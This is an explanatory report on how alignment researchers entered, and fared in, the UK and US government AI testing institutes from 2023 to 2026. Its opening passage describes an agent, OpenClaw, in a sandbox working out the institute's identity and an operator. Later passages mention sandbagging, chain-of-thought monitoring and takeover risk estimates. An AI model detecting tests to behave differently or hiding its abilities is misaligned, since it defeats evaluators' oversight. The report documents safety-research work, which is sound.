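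Staff also look for weaknesses in their own tests. In an April 2026 experiment described on its website, the AI Security Institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can work out where it is may realise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, which would make the results misleading.

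### The renaming and the changes of prime minister

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute, and Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. He argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the name matched what most people would expect such a body to do.

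The institute's mandate changed less than its new name suggested. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department covered. He set up a team to work with the Home Office on research into criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. Much of this was already within its remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had put safety and security in scope and committed the institute to looking at open-source systems. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had joined the advisory board in 2023.

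Kyle's letter still covered the risk that matters most to alignment researchers. Citing the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, he wrote that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

Critics worried about the institute's links with the military. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the weaknesses of these models could themselves threaten national security. Kyle's letter described the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. The letter shows closer ties with defence, but not that the institute was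 helping the armed forces adopt AI.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Ilott returned to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This taskforce is separate from the 2023 one, despite the similar name. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

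Each government continued to fund the institute, but published figures for its budget differ. The institute put its funding at £66 million a year in 2026, while The New York Times reported £360 million. The larger figure must be a total for several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at the 2026 rate. The taskforce's original £100 million plus four years at that rate would come to £364 million, though the match may be a coincidence. The newspaper compared the £360 million (about $480 million) with the $10 million that the US institute would receive in 2026, which makes the British institute look 48 times as well funded. On yearly figures, the ratio is about nine to one.

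In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a wider package, which HM Treasury set out in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the £120 million covers three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

The institute's leadership has been less stable than its funding. Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, became director in 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. That year the institute also lost Irving, its chief scientist, and Leung, its chief technology officer. Irving left for family reasons. The Cabinet Office said Leung gave up her full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the new taskforce. Neither blamed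 a change in policy. Their departures left the institute short of senior technical people, and in October it was inviting expressions of interest in a research director post.

### Did alignment work survive?

Alignment work continued after the renaming and probably grew, though the institute has not published how many people did it each year. Hogarth's four testing areas of February 2024 didn't include alignment by name, although he promised more basic safety research in the months ahead. By 2026, the institute listed alignment and control among its seven research areas.

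The institute added several alignment projects in the year of the renaming. Beaumont (2025) reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had expanded its alignment tests and tried out ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. It had also released ControlArena, a free tool for control research, and begun a partnership with Google DeepMind whose subjects included chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers to spot bad intentions.

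The institute also pays outside researchers to work on alignment through the Alignment Project, which is further evidence that the government did not want to drop the subject. The institute advertised more than £15 million in grants in 2026, equal to 23% of one year's budget. That sum is hard to compare with staff spending, because the institute spoke of "mobilising" the money, which may include contributions from partners, and described the grants as covering several kinds of risk.

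The institute's job advertisements in October 2026 still included an alignment team. Its one opening was to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. Depending on the projects, that work could be close to alignment research or fairly far from it, so a team's name is only a rough guide to what its members study. Irving's departure may matter more to alignment research there than the change of name did, because he was the institute's most experienced alignment researcher.

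### Influence on policy

The institute's influence is clearest at the international summits it helped prepare. The first was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and opened with demonstrations by the taskforce's researchers. Just before the summit, the government published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. The 28 signatories, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed that AI "poses significant risks". Nine leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, and the institute soon began testing them. Without the researchers it had already hired, Britain would have had little to demonstrate and nobody to run the tests.

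The summit also commissioned the review led by Bengio that Kyle later cited. Thirty countries took part in the review, and the institute ran the secretariat. The AI Security Institute reported that an interim version came out the week before the Seoul summit of May 2024. At Seoul, the companies made the safety commitments whose wording Irving had helped check. This is a clear case of an alignment researcher advising on an international agreement. But Irving doesn't say which words changed, and the commitments might have been much the same without him.

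The tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had a more visible effect. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. Its staff ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and longer simulations of whole cyber attacks. The model did better than its predecessors on both, with a large gain on the simulations, which are closer to a real intrusion because the model has to carry out many steps in the right order. One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

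The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. On 15 April two ministers wrote to business leaders about the growing threat (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). They cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, as the law firm Wiggin noted in *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. The path from a test to a government action is short and public here. The ministers might have written anyway, since Anthropic had already said that the model was dangerous, but the institute's findings let them rely on their own experts instead of the company's word. The letter does not show whether businesses then improved their security.

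Other claims of influence are harder to check. Beaumont reported that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed dozens of weaknesses in the companies' protections against biological misuse, and that the institute had tested more than 30 models in all. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those weaknesses the companies would have found on their own. Leung visited Australia in 2025 and the country opened its own AI security centre the next year, but it could have copied similar bodies that already existed in several other countries.

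In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judged that Britain had become a global leader in coordinating work on AI safety. They described its approach to regulation as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than the US approach. The institute's record fits that description. It has had most influence where it could offer evidence or expertise, and much less where a company had to be forced to act.

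### No power to insist

The institute has no regulatory power, and ministers did not offer it any in 2025. When members of both Houses of Parliament asked about giving it statutory or binding functions, Clark (2025) and Lloyd (2025), in separate replies titled *AI Security Institute*, both said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them. That approach suits an AI tool in a hospital, which already has a regulator, but it does less about a model that could be dangerous before anyone outside its developer has used it. By October 2026 more people were calling for regulation, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

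Much of the institute's work is also private, and it shares some results only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reason to do so, since a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. But the public therefore cannot judge much of what the institute does or verify Irving's assurance that a lot happens behind the scenes. The institute's level of access is uncertain too. It says that its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development methods, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

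Members of Parliament have also had trouble questioning the institute. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that it had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

The most serious weakness appeared the same month. Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the British testers out of its pre-release checks (Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Some in Britain feared that only Washington would review the most advanced models from then on (Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release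 a week earlier (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

It then emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Five months earlier, the institute's access to Mythos Preview had been the best evidence of its special position.

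Access returned in October, after Narayan lobbied for it. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). New legal powers would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sold it in Britain, but it would have far less power over a model that an American company kept in the United States.

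## How did researchers enter the US executive branch in 2023 and 2024?

Very few alignment researchers seem to have entered the US executive branch in 2023 and 2024. Most of the known AI advisers there came from policy, law or national security. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a lot of technical work at short notice. The US AI Safety Institute took on much of it with about $10 million and, in its first summer, 20 to 25 staff. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, was its best-known alignment researcher, and people were arguing about his appointment before the government announced it.

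### The executive order and the institute

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which gave federal departments instructions on AI that a later president could revoke. Part of it covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security or public health. For example, a model might help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. That last danger is a central subject of alignment research, so officials now had a reason to hire people who had studied it.

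Much of the work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming these models, start developing benchmarks for harmful abilities and help provide places to run the tests. The Energy Department had the same deadline for a plan to build its own tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

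In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI companies that included access to new models before release, so it also needed someone to test them. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. The political philosopher Rob Reich, a senior adviser at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that its main purpose was to design and run the tests.

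The order could not provide money, which has to come from Congress. The 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million to set up the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators praised the funding in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). NIST planned to spend it on a joint research centre, a consortium with industry, and experts in red-teaming and capability tests, according to The Reporter's *Sen. Young leads effort to establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

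Reich, by contrast, said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, and that the Commerce Department had built it with "couch change" left in its budget. Both accounts could be true if the $10 million was permission to spend part of NIST's existing budget rather than extra money. Either way, no law specifically protected the institute, so a new administration could change it without asking Congress.

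### The wider search for AI staff

The executive order also began a "national surge" in hiring AI specialists. Five months later, at the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people for AI-related jobs, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Another 22 had joined through existing programmes that bring technologists into government. Agencies planned to hire at least 500 more by September 2025, excluding the Defense Department, but still expected to be about 350 short.

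These figures are a poor measure of how many alignment researchers joined the government, because the task force counted all "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included product managers, lawyers and recruiters as well as computer scientists. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, was hiring 50 technologists for an AI Corps whose projects included air travel, border security and the fight against child sexual exploitation. An interpretability researcher could have applied, but the work had little to do with whether frontier models were safe.

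### Four ways into a federal job

| Route | Speed | Who pays | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | Fast, with no open competition | Government | Usually ends with the administration |
| Career post | Slow, unless the agency can use direct hire | Government | Strong, but only after probation |
| Term appointment | Slow, unless the agency can use direct hire | Government | Ends after a fixed period |
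| Loan from a university or nonprofit | Depends on the two employers | Often the lender | The person can return to the old job |

People usually get senior White House jobs through political appointment. The president or a department head can choose someone they trust and dismiss that person just as easily.

Career posts are meant to outlast presidents, but new staff lack that protection at first. NIST's scientists and engineers can spend up to three years on probation because the agency thinks one year is often too short to judge research. Under the rules in NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2012), they cannot use the normal federal appeals board if they lose their jobs during that time. The institute was less than three years old when Biden left office. Fortune (2025) reported that most of its staff were still on probation in February 2025.

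In November 2024 the institute advertised for specialists to test models, try to break their safeguards and write better testing software. The terms of the vacancy suggest a fixed-term post, although one website that copied the advertisement labelled the job "permanent". NIST could extend these appointments for up to four years without another competition.

Federal hiring can be slow because officials ordinarily rate and rank every applicant. Agencies with a severe shortage of candidates can use "direct hire", which lets them skip that step and the usual preference for military veterans. The government's personnel office allowed direct hire for AI jobs until 2028, according to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). About 30% of federal AI vacancies had used it by April 2024. The institute's November advertisement was open for only a week.

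The personnel office also allowed temporary appointments for people who supported AI projects. Government Executive reported a maximum length of two years, which may leave out an extension, while the task force reported four. These appointments were for jobs such as recruiting technical staff or studying an agency's needs, so they were of little use to a researcher who wanted to test models.

NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) listed pay of $103,490 to $191,900 for the technical posts. The top of that range was close to the UK institute's limit for staff below its senior leaders. NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024) listed a maximum of $153,354 for a policy analyst working for the institute's leaders, so technical skills brought higher pay. But the task force admitted that the government could not match private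 companies for technical staff. At the middle of the technical range, 25 people would have cost about $3.7 million a year before benefits, over a third of the institute's $10 million.

Technical applicants had to be US citizens, disclose their finances and pass a drug test. They also needed at least a year of specialised experience with AI models, and a degree could not replace it. Unpaid work counted, which may have helped people who had done alignment research independently.

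Reich came by the fourth route. Stanford lent him to the government for his sabbatical and covered his cost, and he joked that being free was one of his chief qualifications. US law lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for someone to work as a full-time federal employee, which Reich found strange. He had a secure job to go back to at Stanford. But having an outside organisation pay an official's salary can raise doubts about whose interests the official serves, as can some placement fellowships.

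Reich didn't think the staff should regard low pay as a great sacrifice. At a team retreat in summer 2024, a colleague thanked everyone for giving up better-paid jobs in industry. Reich replied, in stronger language than this, that they were working on the century's most important technology for the government of the world's most powerful country, and asked whether they would rather be at a poor startup.

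### The first leadership team

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced five senior appointments to the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, 169 days into the 270 that the October 2023 executive order gave NIST to write AI guidelines. Elizabeth Kelly, who had come from the White House, was already the institute's director, and Elham Tabassi was its chief technology officer.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives the backgrounds of the five. Reich was one of them, as was Christiano, who would design and run the tests of frontier models. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies and led an AI division at the University of Southern California. Mara Quintero Campbell, who ran operations, was a lawyer and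 administrator. Mark Latonero, who handled international work, had helped coordinate AI policy at the White House.

Christiano had "the most tech-focused role" of the five, as MeriTalk put it, and he was the only one who clearly came from alignment research. He also had direct experience of the work, because before joining he had started a project to test companies' frontier models from outside, which later became part of METR. NIST listed him as a federal employee, but his published profile doesn't show whether his post was permanent or fixed-term.

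Tony Wang, who was affiliated with the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, joined around the middle of that summer. He probably counts as a technical safety researcher too. The institute may have hired others, but it did not publish a list of its staff and their earlier careers.

### The dispute over Christiano

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. The movement tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others, and many of its members consider a future AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. Its reputation had suffered because Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been one of its best-known supporters.

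The report relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation". It didn't give the number of staff who had threatened to leave or make clear whether its sources worked at NIST. One source alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling anyone. VentureBeat also reported that the appointment was said to have come directly from Raimondo. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied to its requests for comment when it published the story.

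The April announcement confirmed that Raimondo appointed Christiano, but it doesn't show that she bypassed the normal process. Direct hire lets an agency act quickly within the rules, and an outsider could easily mistake it for favouritism. The anonymous sources are still the only evidence for the threats to resign, and there seems to be no public record of anyone carrying them out. Some staff probably did object, but the evidence doesn't show how many or how strongly.

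Other critics focused on Christiano's predictions. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* (2024) claimed that he saw the odds of AI "eradicating humanity as a coin flip". The figure came from his 2023 remark that there was about a 50% chance of "doom" once AI reached human level. When his appointment became official, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" in its headline.

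Christiano used "doom" to mean something broader than extinction. In a fuller set of estimates published in 2023, he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| How the future goes wrong | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by people take over | 15% |
| Those systems stay under control, but more advanced AI that they build takes over | 7% |
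| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Some other lasting mistake, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Christiano put the chance that most people would die within those ten years at 20%, with 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes. The coin-flip description therefore more than doubled his estimate, which was for the death of most people, not everyone. He also warned that the numbers were rough guesses and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

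Christiano put the risk of a takeover by AI systems that people had built at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and 15% if people made realistic efforts. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to work on tests and safeguards. But his forecast of a 20% chance that most people will die is still extraordinary, and correcting the number would not have satisfied critics who thought the institute should concentrate on present harms such as bias and misinformation.

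Critics had better evidence for the wider influence of effective altruism. The Daily Beast reported that the think tank RAND had helped shape Biden's order and had received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about a possible institute grant to RAND, complaining that NIST had been secretive and had announced no competition for the money. Unlike the threats to resign, this complaint came from named politicians, but it was about how NIST chose whom to fund, not about Christiano.

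Reich also had links to the movement. He had sat on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when Open Philanthropy grew out of it, and said he had a love-hate relationship with effective altruists. He thought people worried about human extinction had learned to speak of "catastrophic risk" and to show officials demonstrations involving biological weapons, because those got the attention of national security staff. He said he couldn't point to anyone who had organised this. His account supports the critics' view that the movement sought influence in Washington, but it doesn't show that anyone at the institute distorted a test.

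Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, gave the fullest public defence. He told VentureBeat that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". He also argued that the order's tight deadlines required fast hiring, which people should welcome. The dates support his point about speed. He was only partly right about qualifications, since Christiano was an expert in testing AI models and would have needed help from people who understood weapons.

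Kaushik also said he could understand why NIST's scientists were nervous, since an agency known for careful measurement was now trying to measure hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best people. Her department's announcement didn't address effective altruism or the 50% remark. Raimondo called the five appointees the best in their fields, and NIST's director said they would help establish the measurement science behind safe AI.

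### The White House and other departments

Most of the people who shaped AI policy in the White House were policy specialists. Ben Buchanan, whom Reich called one of the chief architects of the executive order, had come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He advised Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy. Reed's post also made him chair of a new White House AI Council, made up of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials or their delegates.

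The U.S. Digital Service, part of the president's executive office, employed more than 200 technologists and support staff. They mainly improved public services, for example by helping the Social Security Administration use AI. None of the prominent AI advisers in the White House or the departments clearly came from technical safety research. Less senior researchers may have worked there without attracting attention, especially at the Energy Department, which had to build its own tests.

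Researchers who wanted to work on the safety of frontier models had few obvious places to apply. The main one was the US AI Safety Institute, which had a very small staff. Policy specialists had more choice, because nearly every department had to carry out some part of the 2023 executive order on AI.

### What the institute had done by January 2025

The institute's main achievement was formal access to new models. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to major new models from both companies before and after release, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). It would also work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to give them feedback jointly with the UK institute.

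FedScoop reported that the agreements went further than the voluntary commitments 16 companies had already made to the White House, because they gave government staff a way to examine the models. But Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. The American institute therefore depended on the companies' goodwill, as the British one did.

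Reich thought companies had good reasons to keep cooperating. They knew how fast their models were improving and how criminals or hostile states might use them. Government tests let them say they weren't grading their "own homework", and might help them in court if something went badly wrong. The tests also posed a danger for the institute, because the public might take a narrow test for a few national security risks as proof that a model was safe. Its staff repeatedly explained that they did not certify models.

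Within months, the institute used the agreements to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It worked with the UK institute and published the results in late 2024. In July, it had also issued draft guidance on how developers could manage the risk of misuse. Testing was Christiano's main responsibility, but his exact share in this work isn't public.

In November 2024 the institute helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten founding members, including Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Reich said such a network could either bring together democracies that trusted each other or admit any government willing to share scientific methods, since every country has an interest in preventing the worst risks.

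The launch came shortly after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The institute was still recruiting, and its November advertisement sought people to evaluate models in line with Biden's order, which Trump would soon be able to revoke. Reich left on 17 January 2025, partly because he was unsure what would happen to the institute. As far as he knew, no company had withdrawn from the voluntary commitments by then. Most of the staff hired under Biden were still at the institute when he left.

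## What happened to the US posts after January 2025?

Most of the US institute's technical staff seem to have kept their jobs in 2025, although the new administration had reportedly planned to dismiss nearly all of them. The institute continued testing models because President Trump's officials wanted to know about hacking, weapons and Chinese AI. Its position weakened in 2026. It lost two directors between April and July, and officials told it to stop publishing its assessments. By November it still had no permanent director, received only about $10 million a year from Congress, and had reportedly begun answering informally to the White House.

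### The change in priorities

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Fortune pointed out that this did not close the institute. The order had given it work and deadlines, but the institute belonged to the Commerce Department and would stay open unless officials there decided to close it.

Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, announced on LinkedIn that she would leave on Wednesday 5 February, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The following week, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the administration left the institute's staff out of the summit.

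### The threat to probationary staff

A personnel memo endangered the institute more than the repeal of the order did. On the first day of the new administration, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees on probation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that probation applies to new career staff, people who have moved between agencies, and sometimes people who have just become managers. These employees are much easier to dismiss than other federal employees, so they were an obvious target for officials who wanted quick savings.

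Almost everyone at the institute was at risk of dismissal, including people who had spent years elsewhere in government, because the institute was little more than a year old and NIST's probation periods are long. An older office of the same size would have lost only a few recent recruits under the same policy.

On 19 February, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, or about 15% of its staff. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the people running the government's semiconductor programme. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) added that some employees had already received verbal notice, although officials had not decided how many people to dismiss. Fortune concluded that the institute was "effectively done for".

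Former officials and outside groups argued that the cuts would hurt the administration's own aims. Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, told Axios (2025) that even if Trump wanted a different policy, he would be better served by keeping and expanding the technical staff. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said losing those staff would make it harder for the United States to lead in AI.

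On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number in the original plan. Of these, 42 were from the semiconductor offices, and Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute's researchers therefore escaped this round, though some of its administrators may not have. The personnel office also amended its memo to say that it was not ordering agencies to dismiss anyone. Three days after the cuts, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the threat to the institute had not materialized.

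Some people left anyway, but nobody has published a list of them or their reasons. Paul Christiano was still head of AI safety in summer 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though he had left by November. Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it has some sympathy with people worried about AI risk. It described the institute's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and put the British institute's staff at more than three times the American total. If it counted about 100 people in Britain, the US institute had around 30, compared with 20 to 25 in its first summer, which would suggest that it did not shrink under Trump.

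### How testing continued

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long, and that these would no longer limit innovators. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also lists the renamed body's tasks, many of them similar to the old institute's. It would sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

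Biden's order had covered the same dangers. A researcher who measures whether a model helps a beginner make a chemical weapon can use the same test whether the official in charge talks about safety or security. The new description also suited the companies, because it made the institute their main contact in government without giving it power to regulate them.

Other parts of the job changed more. Lutnick wanted the institute to compare American models with those of rival countries and to look for backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone control or misuse a system. He also gave it the diplomatic task of resisting foreign rules he considered a burden on American technology. His statement did not mention AI systems that evade human control, a danger Biden's order had named. The words "such as" left some room to study it, and searching a foreign model for covert behaviour takes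 similar skills. But an alignment researcher would have found it harder to justify work on control for its own sake.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave the institute another purpose, which was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions and to publish the results "as appropriate". That year the institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found serious security weaknesses, which gave American businesses a reason to be careful about using the models. In 2026 it assessed a later model, DeepSeek V4.

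The institute also expanded its work with American companies, announcing new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the institute had continued to evaluate models, although people had expected it to move from safety to promoting AI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of these agreements from its website without explanation. Transformer's sources said that testing continued, and the removal alone doesn't show that the agreements had ended.

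The effect of the tests is harder to judge. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with discovering several weaknesses and the American one with none. The US institute may have reported problems privately or through classified channels, but the comparison suggests that it had less effect on the companies' safeguards, or at least received less credit.

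### The halt in publication

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story.

That order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. This is a plausible reason for the pause, since a detailed public report on a model's hacking ability could reveal part of a classified test or help an attacker. Those risks are a weaker reason to withhold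 a report on political censorship in a Chinese model.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made the first known objection from Congress. On 30 June, he wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to ask that the institute be free to publish where possible. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office, reports his argument that open findings help other researchers build better tests and that the DeepSeek work had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's part in testing and wanted the two bodies to work together.

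The pause had at least one exception, in July, when the American and British institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits for software flaws or conduct offensive cyber operations.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, objected in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) cited reports that the institute's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered how the models manipulated content, and pointed out that the administration's own plan had called for this information. He also asked why officials had blocked the institute's assessments and removed the documents about its testing agreements, and requested answers by 1 September.

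No answer from Lutnick has become public. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. This limits public knowledge and also affects recruitment, because secret reports do little for the reputation of a researcher who plans to return to a university or lab after a few years.

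### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, two months before the pause, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, to direct the institute, then replaced him within days. Burns had worked at OpenAI, where he was the lead author of a 2023 study of whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. According to his LinkedIn profile, he had been a member of Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024.

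At the time, the administration was in a legal battle with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. The government still wanted the company's technology, and the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview.

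Mitchell (2026) reported the Commerce Department's version on 23 April in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, published by The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. The Washington Post published a different account the next day, which Hansen later summarised for the technology news site MeriTalk.

| Question | The Washington Post's account | The Commerce Department's account |
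|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started the job? | Yes, and officials asked him to resign | No, he was still going through onboarding |
| Who changed the plan? | The White House | The Commerce Department |
| Why? | The White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic | The department wanted "a different direction" |

The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because new federal employees spend their first days on paperwork and training. Burns could have been both in the job and still onboarding. The Daily Signal itself seems to have had trouble with this point. Its article first said that Burns would leave the institute, but the site later changed this, according to a note at the end. Most later reports followed the Post's account. Transformer wrote that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, and the Associated Press wrote that he was hired and then fired within days.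 These reports may not be independent, because the Post's story was already well known when they appeared.

In its statement, the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and praised his replacement, but it did not explain the change or deny that Anthropic was the reason. The Post's explanation fits Anthropic's bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and nobody has publicly offered a better one. But it is odd that the White House discovered the connection so late, since anyone could have found it on LinkedIn. Perhaps nobody there had checked, or the people who objected to Burns had not helped choose him.

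There was also an ordinary reason to hesitate. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so a director who had just left the company might have had to stay out of some of the institute's most important work. The government could have handled this through its usual conflict-of-interest rules, and the department did not mention the issue.

Burns lost his post because someone more powerful had changed their mind, and reactions focused on the loss of a technical leader. Khanna called him a "respected AI researcher", wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer, and asked Lutnick for the specific justification. Transformer also praised Burns and attributed the decision partly to the quarrel with Anthropic. In 2024, by contrast, the commerce secretary had appointed Christiano despite the reported objections of NIST staff.

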